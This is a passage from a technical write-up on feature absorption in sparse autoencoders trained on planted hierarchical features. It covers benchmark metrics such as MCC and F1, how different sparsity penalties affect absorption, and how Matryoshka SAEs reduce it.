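If the child's strength is always a fixed multiple $r$ of the parent's, the vector on a child input is $x_p(p + rc)$. Its direction never changes, so one latent fits it with no error however much $x_p$ varies. The data then give no reason to prefer $\{p, c\}$ to $\{p, p+rc\}$.

In SynthSAEBench the child has some random variation of its own, so the ratio of child strength to parent strength is not fixed. In the two-feature example with both standard deviations equal to $s$, the benchmark's magnitude scaling cuts the error of a merged latent from $s^2$ to about $s^2/2$. With numbers closer to the benchmark's, such as a parent with average strength 5, a child with average strength 4.5 and standard deviations of 0.5, the error falls from 0.25 to about 0.14. Omitting an active feature adds an error of around 16 or more, since average strengths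 are at least 4.

Some child features in SynthSAEBench fire at a nearly constant magnitude. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw each feature's standard deviation from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, then take the absolute value. About one feature in ten therefore has a standard deviation below 0.1. When such a feature is a child, merging it with its parent leaves a squared error of less than 0.01. The benchmark still counts the merge as a mistake, even though the merged feature describes the data almost perfectly.

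This is a reason to report results with and without scaling. If real features scale with their parents, activation vectors alone may not contain enough information to separate parents from children. Separating them would then require other evidence, such as how later layers of the model use the two directions.

### How researchers score a dictionary

The most direct check is a heatmap of the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and each true feature's direction, with one row per latent and one column per feature. If the method has recovered the planted directions and the rows are in the right order, the heatmap has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An absorbed parent appears as an extra bright cell in the child's row. Bussmann and colleagues use heatmaps for their 20 features, next to plots that show on which inputs each latent and each feature fires. People can read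 a heatmap with 400 cells, but an SAE with 4,096 latents on SynthSAEBench-16k would need 67 million, so researchers need single-number summaries.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(a)}$$

It equals 1 when the reconstruction is perfect. L0 is the average number of active latents per input, which researchers compare with the average number of active true features.

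The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures directions. It pairs latents with features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $L$ is the number of latents and $N$ is the number of features.

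Uniqueness and the classification scores use a looser matching, which assigns each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, even if another latent is already matched to that feature. Uniqueness is the number of distinct matched features divided by the number of latents. Precision is the share of a latent's firings on which its matched feature also fires, and recall is the share of the feature's firings on which the latent fires. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average each score over all latents and count a latent as firing whenever its activation is above zero.

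In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent has a cosine similarity of 1 with $p$, and the child's latent has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with both $p$ and $c$. The best one-to-one pairing matches the parent's latent to $p$ and the child's latent to $c$, so MCC is $(1 + 0.71)/2 \approx 0.85$. The parent is active on 25% of inputs. Its latent fires on 20% of inputs, always correctly, so the latent has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89.

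The child's latent is harder to score because its best match is a tie. If the program assigns it to $c$, precision and recall are both 1. If the program assigns it to $p$, recall falls to 0.05/0.25 = 0.2 and F1 to 0.33, and uniqueness falls to one half because both latents now have the same match. The dictionary is identical in both cases:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | L0 | MCC | Recall of parent's latent | Average F1 | Uniqueness |
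|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{p, c\}$, planted | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{p, c + 0.5p\}$, partly absorbed | 1 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{p, p + c\}$, child's latent assigned to $c$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.94 | 1 |
| $\{p, p + c\}$, child's latent assigned to $p$ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

Exact ties are rare, but small differences in strength decide whether a latent is matched to the parent or the child. Parents in SynthSAEBench are on average slightly stronger than their children, so a latent that has fully absorbed a parent tends to lie slightly closer to the parent than to the child, and its F1 will be low. With fixed strengths, a child with 0.99 times its parent's strength and one with 1.01 times would produce almost identical dictionaries but very different average F1 scores.

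### What the scores can miss

Explained variance is 1 in every row of the table, so it cannot detect absorption when strengths are fixed. It can also be low for a dictionary that has recovered its features perfectly. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) builds a "perfect oracle" for SynthSAEBench-16k as a reference point. The oracle's 4,096 latents have exactly the directions and activations of the first 4,096 true features, so its MCC and F1 are 1 by construction. It still omits the other 12,288 features, about nine of which are active on an average input.

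MCC depends only on the set of decoder directions, so shuffling them among the latents would leave it unchanged, even though every latent would then contribute the wrong direction to the reconstruction. MCC also differs little between dictionaries that behave quite differently. When a child's latent has $\mu = 0.8$, MCC is 0.89 and the parent's latent still fires on every correct input. Under full absorption, MCC is 0.85 and the parent's latent fails to fire on a fifth of those inputs. A random dictionary would score roughly 0.15 in SynthSAEBench-16k, the typical cosine similarity between a random direction and the closest feature.

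MCC averages over matched pairs, so it gives little weight to the root features, which matter most for hierarchy. The 128 roots of SynthSAEBench-16k account for at most about 3% of MCC in an SAE with 4,096 latents. A dictionary with no latent for any root could still score 0.97 if every other pair matched perfectly.

F1 has a similar gap because it is averaged over latents, not features. Suppose a parent has four mutually exclusive, equally common children and never fires alone. A dictionary with one latent for each combination, $p + c_1$ to $p + c_4$, reproduces the data exactly. If each latent's best match is the child, the average F1 and the uniqueness are both 1, although the parent has no latent of its own.

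Starting from the features can avoid this. Peng and colleagues do so on two text embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a single vector. They label inputs using three real hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species). For each label, they find the latent and activation threshold with the highest F1, then report that pair's F1 on held-out data. In the example with four children, the best latent for the parent fires on only a quarter of the parent's inputs, so the parent's F1 would be 0.4 and the gap would be obvious. This method would work just as well on a planted tree, where every feature already has labels.

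Choosing a threshold also keeps very weak activations from counting as firing. If strengths vary with $s = 0.05$, an absorbed parent's latent can fire on the half of child inputs where the parent is stronger than the child, to make up the difference. Its average strength on those inputs is about 0.06, compared with 1 when the parent is alone. If any activation above zero counts as firing, the latent's recall rises from 0.8 to 0.9, even though it is still practically inactive on child inputs.

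In the two-feature example, absorption lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25. L0 is a weaker sign of absorption in a large dictionary, because false firings elsewhere can bring the average back up. Tuning an SAE to the true L0, as Bussmann and colleagues did, fixes L0 in advance, so it can no longer be used to detect absorption.

Direction scores can rise while firing scores fall. On SynthSAEBench, the wider spread of strengths that lowered every SAE's F1 also raised its MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that widely varying strengths make directions stand out, which fits the calculation above, since a merged latent's error grows with $s^2$. Chanin also found that MCC stays high as L0 increases, whereas F1 declines past an optimal L0 for most kinds of SAE. He treats MCC and F1 as measures of different qualities, and counts another metric as successful if it tracks either one.

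### Checking indirect measures against the planted answer

Chanin used the two scores to test three of the indirect measures that researchers apply to language models. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k, five kinds at seven L0 settings each, and made synthetic versions of the three measures.

Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from a handful of latents. When the classifier used one latent to detect one of the 4,096 most frequent features, the SAEs' ranking by probing had a correlation of 0.70 with their ranking by MCC. But with 16 latents, the classifier was more than 99% accurate for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier that combines several latents can make up for an absorbed parent by adding the child's latents, so high accuracy is weak evidence that any one latent is right.

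Targeted probe perturbation is more relevant to hierarchy because Chanin applied it to groups of four siblings at the bottom level of the trees. It removes the latents most important for detecting one sibling and measures how much more this harms detection of that sibling than of the other three. At the standard setting of ten latents, its correlation with MCC was −0.03.

The third measure, spurious correlation removal, trains a classifier on two concepts that always occur together, then removes latents associated with the unwanted one and measures how much of the bias disappears. The perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on this measure. These correlations apply to one synthetic model, and Chanin found that some changed considerably on variants of it. The oracle result is harder to dismiss, because a sound measure should not score an imperfect dictionary above a perfect one.

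### Scoring the links between parents and children

SynthSAEBench scores latents one at a time and never compares the recovered tree with the planted one, so a flat list of correct features would get a perfect score. This is reasonable for a flat SAE, which has no explicit tree. Its latents may still form an implicit tree, though, if some fire only when others do, and researchers have several ways to look for such links.

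Bussmann and colleagues draw trees with a directed version of masked cosine similarity. For two latents A and B, they compute the cosine similarity between the latents' activations on only the inputs where B is active. They then multiply by the ratio of B's largest activation to A's, and make A a parent of B if the result is above 0.6. In the two-feature example, the planted dictionary scores 1 and the absorbed one scores 0, since the parent's latent is never active when the child's is. To avoid this problem, they take the parent from a small SAE and the children from a larger one. If a latent qualifies for several parents, the drawing keeps only the best. They present the trees as a way to find likely cases of absorption and warn against reading them as the full structure of the model.

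In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) start from a simpler test, activation coverage, which is the share of the child latent's firings on which the parent also fires. They show that it produces false pairs. One latent in their SAE had no discernible meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, and most of the more selective latents had perfect coverage under it. Another fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also weakly on words such as "Republican", so a latent for political words passed as its child.

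They therefore add a reconstruction condition:

$$S = \min\big(d^*_c \cdot d_c,\; d^*_c \cdot d_p\big)$$

Here $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions of the child and parent latents. $d^*_c$ is the true direction of the child concept, which Cao and colleagues estimate by training a linear classifier to detect the inputs on which the child latent fires. The score is high only if both latents point towards the child concept. It was correctly low for the political latent as a child of the time latent.

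On planted data, the result depends on how the child concept's direction, $d^*_c$, is defined. In the two-feature example, a "Lily" input has the activation $p + c$. If $d^*_c$ is the direction of $p + c$, the planted and absorbed dictionaries both score 0.71, and only coverage distinguishes them. If $d^*_c$ is the direction a classifier needs to separate $p + c$ from $p$, it is just $c$, which is perpendicular to $p$, so the planted link would score 0. The condition fits a view in which a child's direction already contains its parent's, but the generators here make the two perpendicular.

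Cao and colleagues tested the condition on latents from language models. A planted tree would supply true links to check it against. One could match latents to features, list the pairs of latents with high coverage, and count how many planted links are in the list and how many listed pairs are not in the tree. The second count matters because SynthSAEBench-16k includes features that fire on up to 40% of inputs, and a coverage test with a low threshold would link them to many unrelated features.

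### Should a parent's latent contain some of its children?

Noa Nabeshima, who developed Matryoshka SAEs with Bussmann, has questioned whether the planted directions should always be the standard of correctness. Take a parent with two mutually exclusive children, each active on 40% of the parent's inputs. The activation vectors form three clusters: $p + c_1$, $p + c_2$, and, for the remaining 20% of inputs, $p$ alone. The cosine similarity between any two clusters is at least 0.5. Nabeshima suggests that a reasonable dictionary might have one latent that fires on all three clusters and one for each cluster separately. The shared latent's direction would include a little of both children.

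For a single latent representing all three clusters, the direction with the smallest squared error is proportional to $p + 0.43c_1 + 0.43c_2$. It has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with $p$ and 0.36 with each child. Its average squared error on the parent's inputs is 0.46, compared with 0.80 for $p$ itself. The mixed latent can also fire on exactly the inputs where the parent does, so it would get a perfect score on metrics based on firing and lose points only on metrics based on direction.

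There are good reasons to give it a lower score. Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the activations or removing it. Adding a "female name" direction that contains some "Lily" and some "Mary" would push the model towards those two names in particular. The other latents also have to compensate. On an input with $c_1$, the shared latent adds some $c_2$ that is not in the input, so the latent for the first child must include a negative amount of $c_2$.

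The mixture also depends on the training data. If each child fired on 10% of the parent's inputs instead of 40%, the best single direction would be about $p + 0.11c_1 + 0.11c_2$, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to $p$. Similarly, training a dictionary on text where the names Lily and Mary appear more often would produce a different "female name" direction from the same language model.

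## Why do flat sparse autoencoders absorb parent features?

A flat SAE absorbs a parent feature because doing so lowers the sparsity penalty without changing the reconstruction, which reduces the training loss. In the two-feature example, we can calculate the exact reduction.

### The saving in the two-feature example

The L1 penalty is proportional to the total activation strength of all latents. With the planted dictionary $\{p, c\}$, this total averages $0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30$ per input. With the absorbed dictionary, the diagonal latent fires at strength $\sqrt{2}$ on child inputs, so the average is $0.20 + 0.05 \times 1.414 = 0.271$. L0 also falls, from 0.30 to 0.25.

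Chanin and colleagues give encoder and decoder weights for the whole range between these two dictionaries. With $\mu$ as the share of the parent that the child's latent carries, the weights are:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Activation on $p$ | Activation on $p + c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parent's | $p - \mu c$ | $p$ | 1 | $1 - \mu$ |
| child's | $c$ | $c + \mu p$ | 0 | 1 |

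Each activation is the dot product of the latent's encoder direction and the input, with negative values set to zero. These activations give the exact fits from the previous section, so the reconstruction error is zero for every $\mu$ from 0 to 1. The term $-\mu c$ in the parent's encoder lowers the latent's activation only when the child is present, and at $\mu = 1$ it cancels the activation completely. The decoder direction of the parent's latent is still $p$, so a researcher who looked only at that direction would see nothing wrong.

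These weights leave the child's decoder direction longer than 1, which puts the L1 cost of full absorption at 0.25. If every decoder direction has length 1, as is usual for L1 SAEs, the cost is

$$0.20 + 0.05\left(1 - \mu + \sqrt{1 + \mu^2}\right)$$

This falls steadily from 0.30 at $\mu = 0$ to 0.271 at $\mu = 1$, so gradient descent has a downhill path from the planted dictionary to the absorbed one.

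No exact dictionary has a lower L1 penalty than the absorbed one. By the triangle inequality, if latents with unit directions add up to a vector, their strengths must sum to at least the length of that vector. The average length of the activation vectors here is $0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} = 0.271$, which equals the absorbed dictionary's L1 penalty. Reducing $\lambda$ shrinks the absorbed dictionary's advantage but never reverses it, because both dictionaries have zero error.

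### What trained SAEs learned on a single pair

Chanin and colleagues trained their L1 SAE on 100 million activation vectors with $\lambda = 0.00003$, and the result matched this arithmetic. In the run with a hierarchy, the SAE learned the weights in the table with $\mu = 1$.

Their variants produced partial absorption, in which the parent's latent fires on child inputs but more weakly than it should. They published sample activations for two of these, and the value of $\mu$ can be worked out from them:

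| Variant | Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child fires alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

In the first variant, $\mu = 0.78$ fits every row. The child's latent should then fire at $\sqrt{1 + 0.78^2} = 1.27$, and the parent's latent should fire at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or not at all if that is negative. The SAE has put as much of the parent into the child's latent as it can while seldom adding too much. If the parent's strength has a standard deviation of 0.1, it falls below 0.78 on only about 1.5% of child inputs. If it has a variance of 0.1, the other published figure, it falls below 0.78 on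 about a quarter of them, and only a penalty thousands of times stronger than the stated one could make up for the reconstruction error. The experiment therefore more likely used a standard deviation of 0.1.

In the second variant, $\mu = 1/3$ fits all the rows. Absorption now causes reconstruction error, because when the child fires alone its latent adds some of the parent, which is not in the input. At $\mu = 1/3$ the squared error on these inputs is 0.1. For the L1 loss to reach its minimum there, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.04, far above the 0.00003 of the main experiment, so this run probably used a stronger penalty or a differently scaled loss. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* also reports that absorption under imperfect co-occurrence depends on the strength of the penalty, whereas in a strict hierarchy any positive penalty is enough.

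### Larger trees

Bussmann and colleagues trained a flat SAE with 20 latents on their tree of 20 features for 40,000 steps of 200 vectors each. The number of latents matched the number of features and the directions were perpendicular, so neither a shortage of latents nor superposition could cause errors. The parents' latents still did not fire when their children did. In the heatmap, the children's latents overlapped strongly with their parents' directions. They show this in plots and give no score for the flat SAE, so we can't tell whether it recovered some parents better than others.

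In the earlier 30-dimensional version of this test, Nabeshima replaced the L1 penalty with a logarithmic one, and the flat SAE developed the same holes. The feature strengths varied by only about 5%, so merging features added little reconstruction error.

An SAE may also get stuck in absorption when a better dictionary exists. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchical concepts create absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training loss, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement. In the paper's dog-breed example, one latent responds only to border collies and another responds to the other three breeds. The theorem covers parents that never fire without a child.

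### How the type of penalty changes the incentive

Researchers have replaced the L1 penalty with other ways to enforce sparsity, partly because L1 shrinks activations, but these replacements do not remove the incentive to absorb parent features. The table below gives the penalty for three dictionaries in the two-feature example, scaled so that one latent firing at strength 1 has a penalty of 1. The logarithmic row uses $\log(1 + 10f)$ and the tanh row uses $\tanh(2f)$, where $f$ is a latent's strength. Both formulas are illustrative, not the exact settings of any experiment.

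| Penalty | Planted, $\mu = 0$ | Half absorbed, $\mu = 0.5$ | Fully absorbed, $\mu = 1$ | Saving from full absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.300 | 0.281 | 0.271 | 10% |
| logarithmic | 0.300 | 0.289 | 0.257 | 14% |
| tanh | 0.300 | 0.290 | 0.252 | 16% |
| L0 (number of active latents) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 17% |

All four penalties are lowest for the absorbed dictionary. Those that come closer to counting active latents fall more under full absorption, but less at the start. Under L1, the penalty falls at close to its maximum rate as soon as $\mu$ begins to increase, whereas a pure L0 penalty doesn't fall until the parent's latent switches off completely. An SAE with an L0-like penalty might therefore stay near the planted dictionary if it started there, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

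JumpReLU SAEs are trained with L0-like penalties, and their thresholds can also turn partial absorption into full absorption. If partial absorption reduces the parent's latent to 0.2 on child inputs and its threshold is 0.3, the latent outputs zero on those inputs. Variation in feature strengths discourages absorption. If the parent's and child's strengths both have standard deviation $s$, merging them adds an error of $s^2$ to each child input and saves one active latent, so under an L0 penalty the merge lowers the loss only if $\lambda > s^2$. At $s = 0.1$, $\lambda$ must be above 0.01.

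TopK and BatchTopK have no sparsity penalty and instead limit the number of active latents. Absorption lowers their reconstruction error when the limit is too low to represent every active planted feature. In the two-feature example, if a TopK SAE can use only one latent per input, the planted dictionary leaves out $p$ or $c$ on every child input, which gives a squared error of 1, while the absorbed dictionary has no error. If the SAE can use two latents, both dictionaries reconstruct the inputs exactly and have the same loss.

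In the 12-feature BatchTopK experiment by Chanin and colleagues, the planted features need 2.14 latents per input on average, but the SAE was allowed only two. Full absorption lowers the requirement by 0.24, the rate at which the child fires, to 1.90, which is within the limit. The SAE showed clear absorption, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of a limit slightly below the true L0. (A figure caption gives the limit as 12, but the SAE has only 12 latents, so that would not constrain it.) Rerunning the experiment with a limit of 2.2 would show whether BatchTopK absorbs parents when the limit doesn't require it.

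A much stronger penalty can produce a different error, in which the parent's latent survives and the children disappear. *HiPACE* (2026) calls this absorption too, although the hole is in the children and not the parent. It compares one latent for a whole family with $k$ separate latents for the $k$ active children, and finds that the single latent is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

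where $\alpha$ is the size of the part that distinguishes each child. The formula has a simple reading: dropping $k$ distinguishing parts adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$ and saves $k - 1$ active latents. For two children with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5, far above the penalties in the small experiments here.

### Setting L0 too low or too high

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, studied what happens when an SAE's L0 differs from the true number of active features. Their features are correlated but not strictly nested. A parent and child are a special case of correlated features, and in the two-feature example their firings have a correlation of 0.40, the same as in the paper's first test.

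That test has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2, and feature 0 has a 0.4 correlation with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up some of feature 0, even though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had started this SAE at the correct solution. When they made the correlation negative, the latents picked up a negative amount of feature 0, and with no correlation they picked up none. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

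They then used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with a true L0 of 11. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and at 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. The mixing at low L0 improves reconstruction. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and restricted to the same L0, so choosing between the two by reconstruction error would select the wrong one.

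Their proof of this effect uses two perpendicular features and an SAE that can fire only one latent per input. In the worked example, the first feature (the parent) fires alone on 40% of inputs and together with the second (the child) on another 40%, while the child never fires alone. The planted dictionary has an average squared error of 0.4 because it leaves out the child whenever both fire, while the absorbed dictionary has an error of zero. The proof considers only mixtures in which the second latent keeps its true direction, so it doesn't cover the absorbed dictionary, but it still shows that the planted dictionary is not the best. A second theorem shows that the planted dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low, which explains why starting at the correct solution did not help.

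An L0 that is too low early in training also causes errors that persist after the L0 is corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the L0 gradually to 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then held it there for 5,000 more. The SAE that started at 20 learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents at the end. It is therefore safer to start with an L0 that is too high and lower it to the right value.

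JumpReLU SAEs reached the correct L0 more easily, staying close to 11 over a wide range of penalty strengths. This result may not carry over to strict hierarchies. The correlated features in this test also fire separately, so merging them causes errors. When a child never fires without its parent, merging the two adds little error and uses one fewer active latent, so an L0-like penalty may lead to the L0 of the absorbed dictionary instead.

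When the true L0 is unknown, the overlap between decoder directions can help estimate it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0, across five training runs with different random seeds. This happens because latents that mix in the same correlated features point in similar directions. With 50 features in 40 dimensions, the minimum was still roughly at the true L0.

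### More latents than features

An SAE with extra latents can lower its L1 penalty by giving a combination of features its own latent, even when the features are independent. Suppose the two features of the running example fired independently at the same rates as before, 0.25 and 0.05. They would occur together on 1.25% of inputs. Two latents could not do better than the planted directions, because the SAE also has to represent $c$ alone. With a third latent for the combination, the L1 penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.293 with no reconstruction error. Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and give the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

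Composing two independent features into one latent saves little because they rarely fire together. If each fires on about 1% of inputs, both fire on only about 0.01%. This may be why Conjecture's L1 SAEs in 2022 did nearly as well with dictionaries several times too large. A child feature always fires with its parent, so absorption saves much more than composition at the same firing rates. In a strict hierarchy, absorption also requires no extra latents, since the child's own latent represents both features.

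An SAE with too few latents has a different problem, feature hedging, in which its latents take on parts of features that have no latent of their own. Its ideal L0 is also lower. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE only 25 latents for their 50 features, the latents were cleanest at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that are active at once. Even at that L0, some mixing remained.

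### A test in which flat SAEs did neither

The arithmetic above describes the lowest-loss dictionary, but training doesn't always find it. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran a larger test to map when L1 SAEs recover planted features and when they merge them. The test used 256 features in 64 dimensions, arranged in 128 potential parent-child pairs. Each feature fires on one input in 32 with a strength between 1 and 2, but a child in a nested pair fires only when its parent does, on one input in 1,024. Plascencia varied the share of nested pairs from none to all, the L1 penalty from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the number of latents.

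None of the 200 SAEs that Plascencia trained in the main experiment recovered the full set of features, and none had a latent that met the definition of a merge. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained on small random batches, the more usual method, gave the same result. The reconstructions were nearly perfect, but the SAEs in the main experiment used 12 to 28 times as many latents as there were active features. With no nesting and the strongest penalty, for example, about 123 of the 256 latents were active on an average input that contained 8 features. The latent closest to a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with it. Training for twice as long changed almost nothing.

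This result is consistent with the experiments on small trees. The SAEs failed just as badly when no pairs were nested, so the hierarchy did not cause the failure. Absorption would also have brought little benefit in these settings. Each child fires about 50 times less often than the child in the two-feature example, and its strength relative to its parent's varies between a half and two, so fully merging the pair would cause large errors. The definition of a merge would also miss most partial absorption, because it excludes any latent with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one feature. For perpendicular features, that excludes every $\mu$ below about 0.48. But the SAEs had so few latents close to any feature that unnoticed partial absorption cannot explain the result.

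The test shows that absorption, as a specific error in an otherwise good dictionary, appears only when the SAE can find the features. Plascencia used a basic L1 SAE, without the usual methods for reviving latents that never fire, and a single random set of feature directions. Conjecture's L1 SAEs recovered 512 features in 256 dimensions with about five active at a time, a less crowded and sparser setting than Plascencia's. Nobody has yet tested where recovery breaks down between these two settings, or whether TopK and JumpReLU SAEs would do better on Plascencia's data.

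### Which parents lose the most

The small experiments measured absorption for one parent-child pair and showed it in plots for a 20-feature tree. None measured how absorption depends on the child's strength, firing rate or depth in the tree. The rest of this subsection is inferred from the L1 penalty, assuming perpendicular features with fixed strengths.

If the parent fires at strength 1 and the child at strength $r$, absorption saves $1 + r - \sqrt{1 + r^2}$ on each child input. This is 0.18 for a child with a fifth of its parent's strength, 0.59 for one of equal strength and 0.90 for one five times as strong, and it never exceeds 1, the penalty on the parent's own latent. Strong children should therefore absorb their parents more readily than weak ones. The total saving is also proportional to how often the child fires.

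When a parent is fully absorbed, its latent fires only on inputs where the parent is active without any of its children, so the latent's recall equals the share of the parent's firings that occur on such inputs. That share is 80% in the two-feature example. It is 10% for a parent whose four mutually exclusive children cover 90% of its firings, and that parent's latent would look like a rare leftover category instead of a general concept.

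Deeper features allow a larger reduction in the sparsity penalty on each input where they fire, but they fire on fewer inputs. A feature at the third level fires together with two ancestors, so a single latent can replace three and reduce the penalty from 3 to $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. Suppose the child in the two-feature example has a child of its own, which fires 20% of the time when its parent does. Full absorption then reduces the penalty by an average of 0.036 per input. About two-thirds of that reduction comes from inputs where only the first two levels fire, because they are four times as common as inputs where all three fire. The pressure to absorb is therefore probably greatest near the root, where features fire often. With full absorption, the root's latent stops firing on every input where a feature below it fires.

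### Repairs that keep the SAE flat

Absorption requires the parent latent's encoder and decoder to differ, since the encoder is $p - c$ and the decoder is $p$. Tying the weights makes each latent use the same direction for both, which prevents absorption. A latent with direction $p$ has the same dot product with $p$ as with $p + c$, so it cannot fire on one and stay silent on the other. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tied weights solve absorption in its toy models, and *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post, confirms this for the simple four-feature case.

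The toy result may depend on how often the child fires. A tied SAE can also reconstruct the two-feature example exactly with the directions $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(p-c)/\sqrt{2}$. Both latents fire when the parent is alone, and only the first fires when the child is present. The L1 penalty is $\sqrt{2}$ each time the parent fires, compared with an average of $1 + \pi$ for the planted dictionary, where $\pi$ is the probability that the child fires when the parent does. At $\pi = 0.2$ the planted dictionary has the lower penalty, 0.30 against 0.354 averaged over all inputs. Above $\pi = 0.41$ the other solution has the lower penalty. The planted dictionary remains a local minimum, so training might still find it, but a test with a more common child, such as the probability of 0.6 used in the 12-feature experiment, would be a harder check on tied weights than the published ones.

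Another option is to penalize overlap between decoder directions. In the two-feature example, the absorbed directions have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and the planted ones have zero, so a penalty on the squared cosine similarity raises the loss only when there is absorption. Full absorption otherwise lowers the loss by $0.029\lambda$, and its squared similarity is 0.5, so a weight above $0.06\lambda$ is enough to give it a higher loss than the planted dictionary. Some partial absorption would remain, because for small $\mu$ the reduction in loss is proportional to $\mu$ while the penalty grows with $\mu^2$. None of the toy experiments described here used this penalty. It also relies on the true directions being perpendicular. If a parent and child overlap in a model, the penalty would push their latents away from the correct directions.

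## What do Matryoshka autoencoders recover, and what do they still get wrong?

A Matryoshka SAE has the same encoder and decoder as a flat SAE and differs only in its training loss. It must reconstruct the input well from the full dictionary and from several shorter prefixes, so an early latent cannot rely on a later one to represent part of its feature. On small planted trees this removes most absorption, but it also causes a milder error, in which the parents' latents include some of their children's directions.

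### The nested loss

Number the latents from 1 to $L$, and let $w_j$ be the decoder direction of latent $j$. The reconstruction from the first $m$ latents is

$$\hat{a}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} f_j\, w_j$$

The Matryoshka loss adds up an ordinary SAE loss for each prefix length $m$ in a set $\mathcal{M}$, which always includes the full length $L$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left( \lVert a - \hat{a}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} |f_j| \right)$$

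With TopK or BatchTopK there is no penalty term. The encoder runs once per input, so a latent fires at the same strength in every prefix that contains it, including the full dictionary. Early latents appear in every term of the sum and late ones in only a few, which pushes general, frequent features towards the front.

Experimenters can either fix the prefix lengths in $\mathcal{M}$ before training or draw new ones at random for every batch. Bussmann and colleagues used fixed lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents for their SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B, and found that using five prefixes increased training time by about half. Their toy experiments used ten random prefixes per batch, consisting of the full dictionary and nine lengths drawn from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short ones. The method is now widely used. According to *Beyond a Bag of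 Features* (2026), the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models were trained with a nested loss of this kind.

### Why the two-feature example favours the planted dictionary

Suppose an SAE has two latents, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains the prefix lengths 1 and 2. The first latent has the parent's direction $p$, and the second represents the child. On a child input, the activation vector is $p + c$. In the planted dictionary, the parent's latent fires, so the length-1 prefix misses only $c$ and has a squared error of 1. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent doesn't fire, so the same prefix reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. Child inputs make up 5% of the data, so absorption adds 0.05 to the prefix's expected squared error.

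| Term in the loss | Planted $\{p, c\}$ | Absorbed $\{p, p+c\}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Error, first latent only | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, first latent only | $0.25\lambda$ | $0.20\lambda$ |
| L1 penalty, both latents | $0.30\lambda$ | $0.271\lambda$ |

Absorption still reduces the penalty, now in both prefixes, by a total of $0.079\lambda$. It lowers the loss only if this reduction exceeds 0.05, which requires $\lambda$ above 0.63. The flat SAE that absorbed the same pair in *A is for Absorption* had $\lambda = 0.00003$, about 20,000 times smaller.

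Partial absorption remains. If the child's latent includes a share $\mu$ of the parent, the error in the short prefix rises by $0.05\mu^2$, while the penalty falls by about $0.10\lambda\mu$ for small $\mu$. The loss is lowest near $\mu = \lambda$, so a weak penalty leaves almost no absorption.

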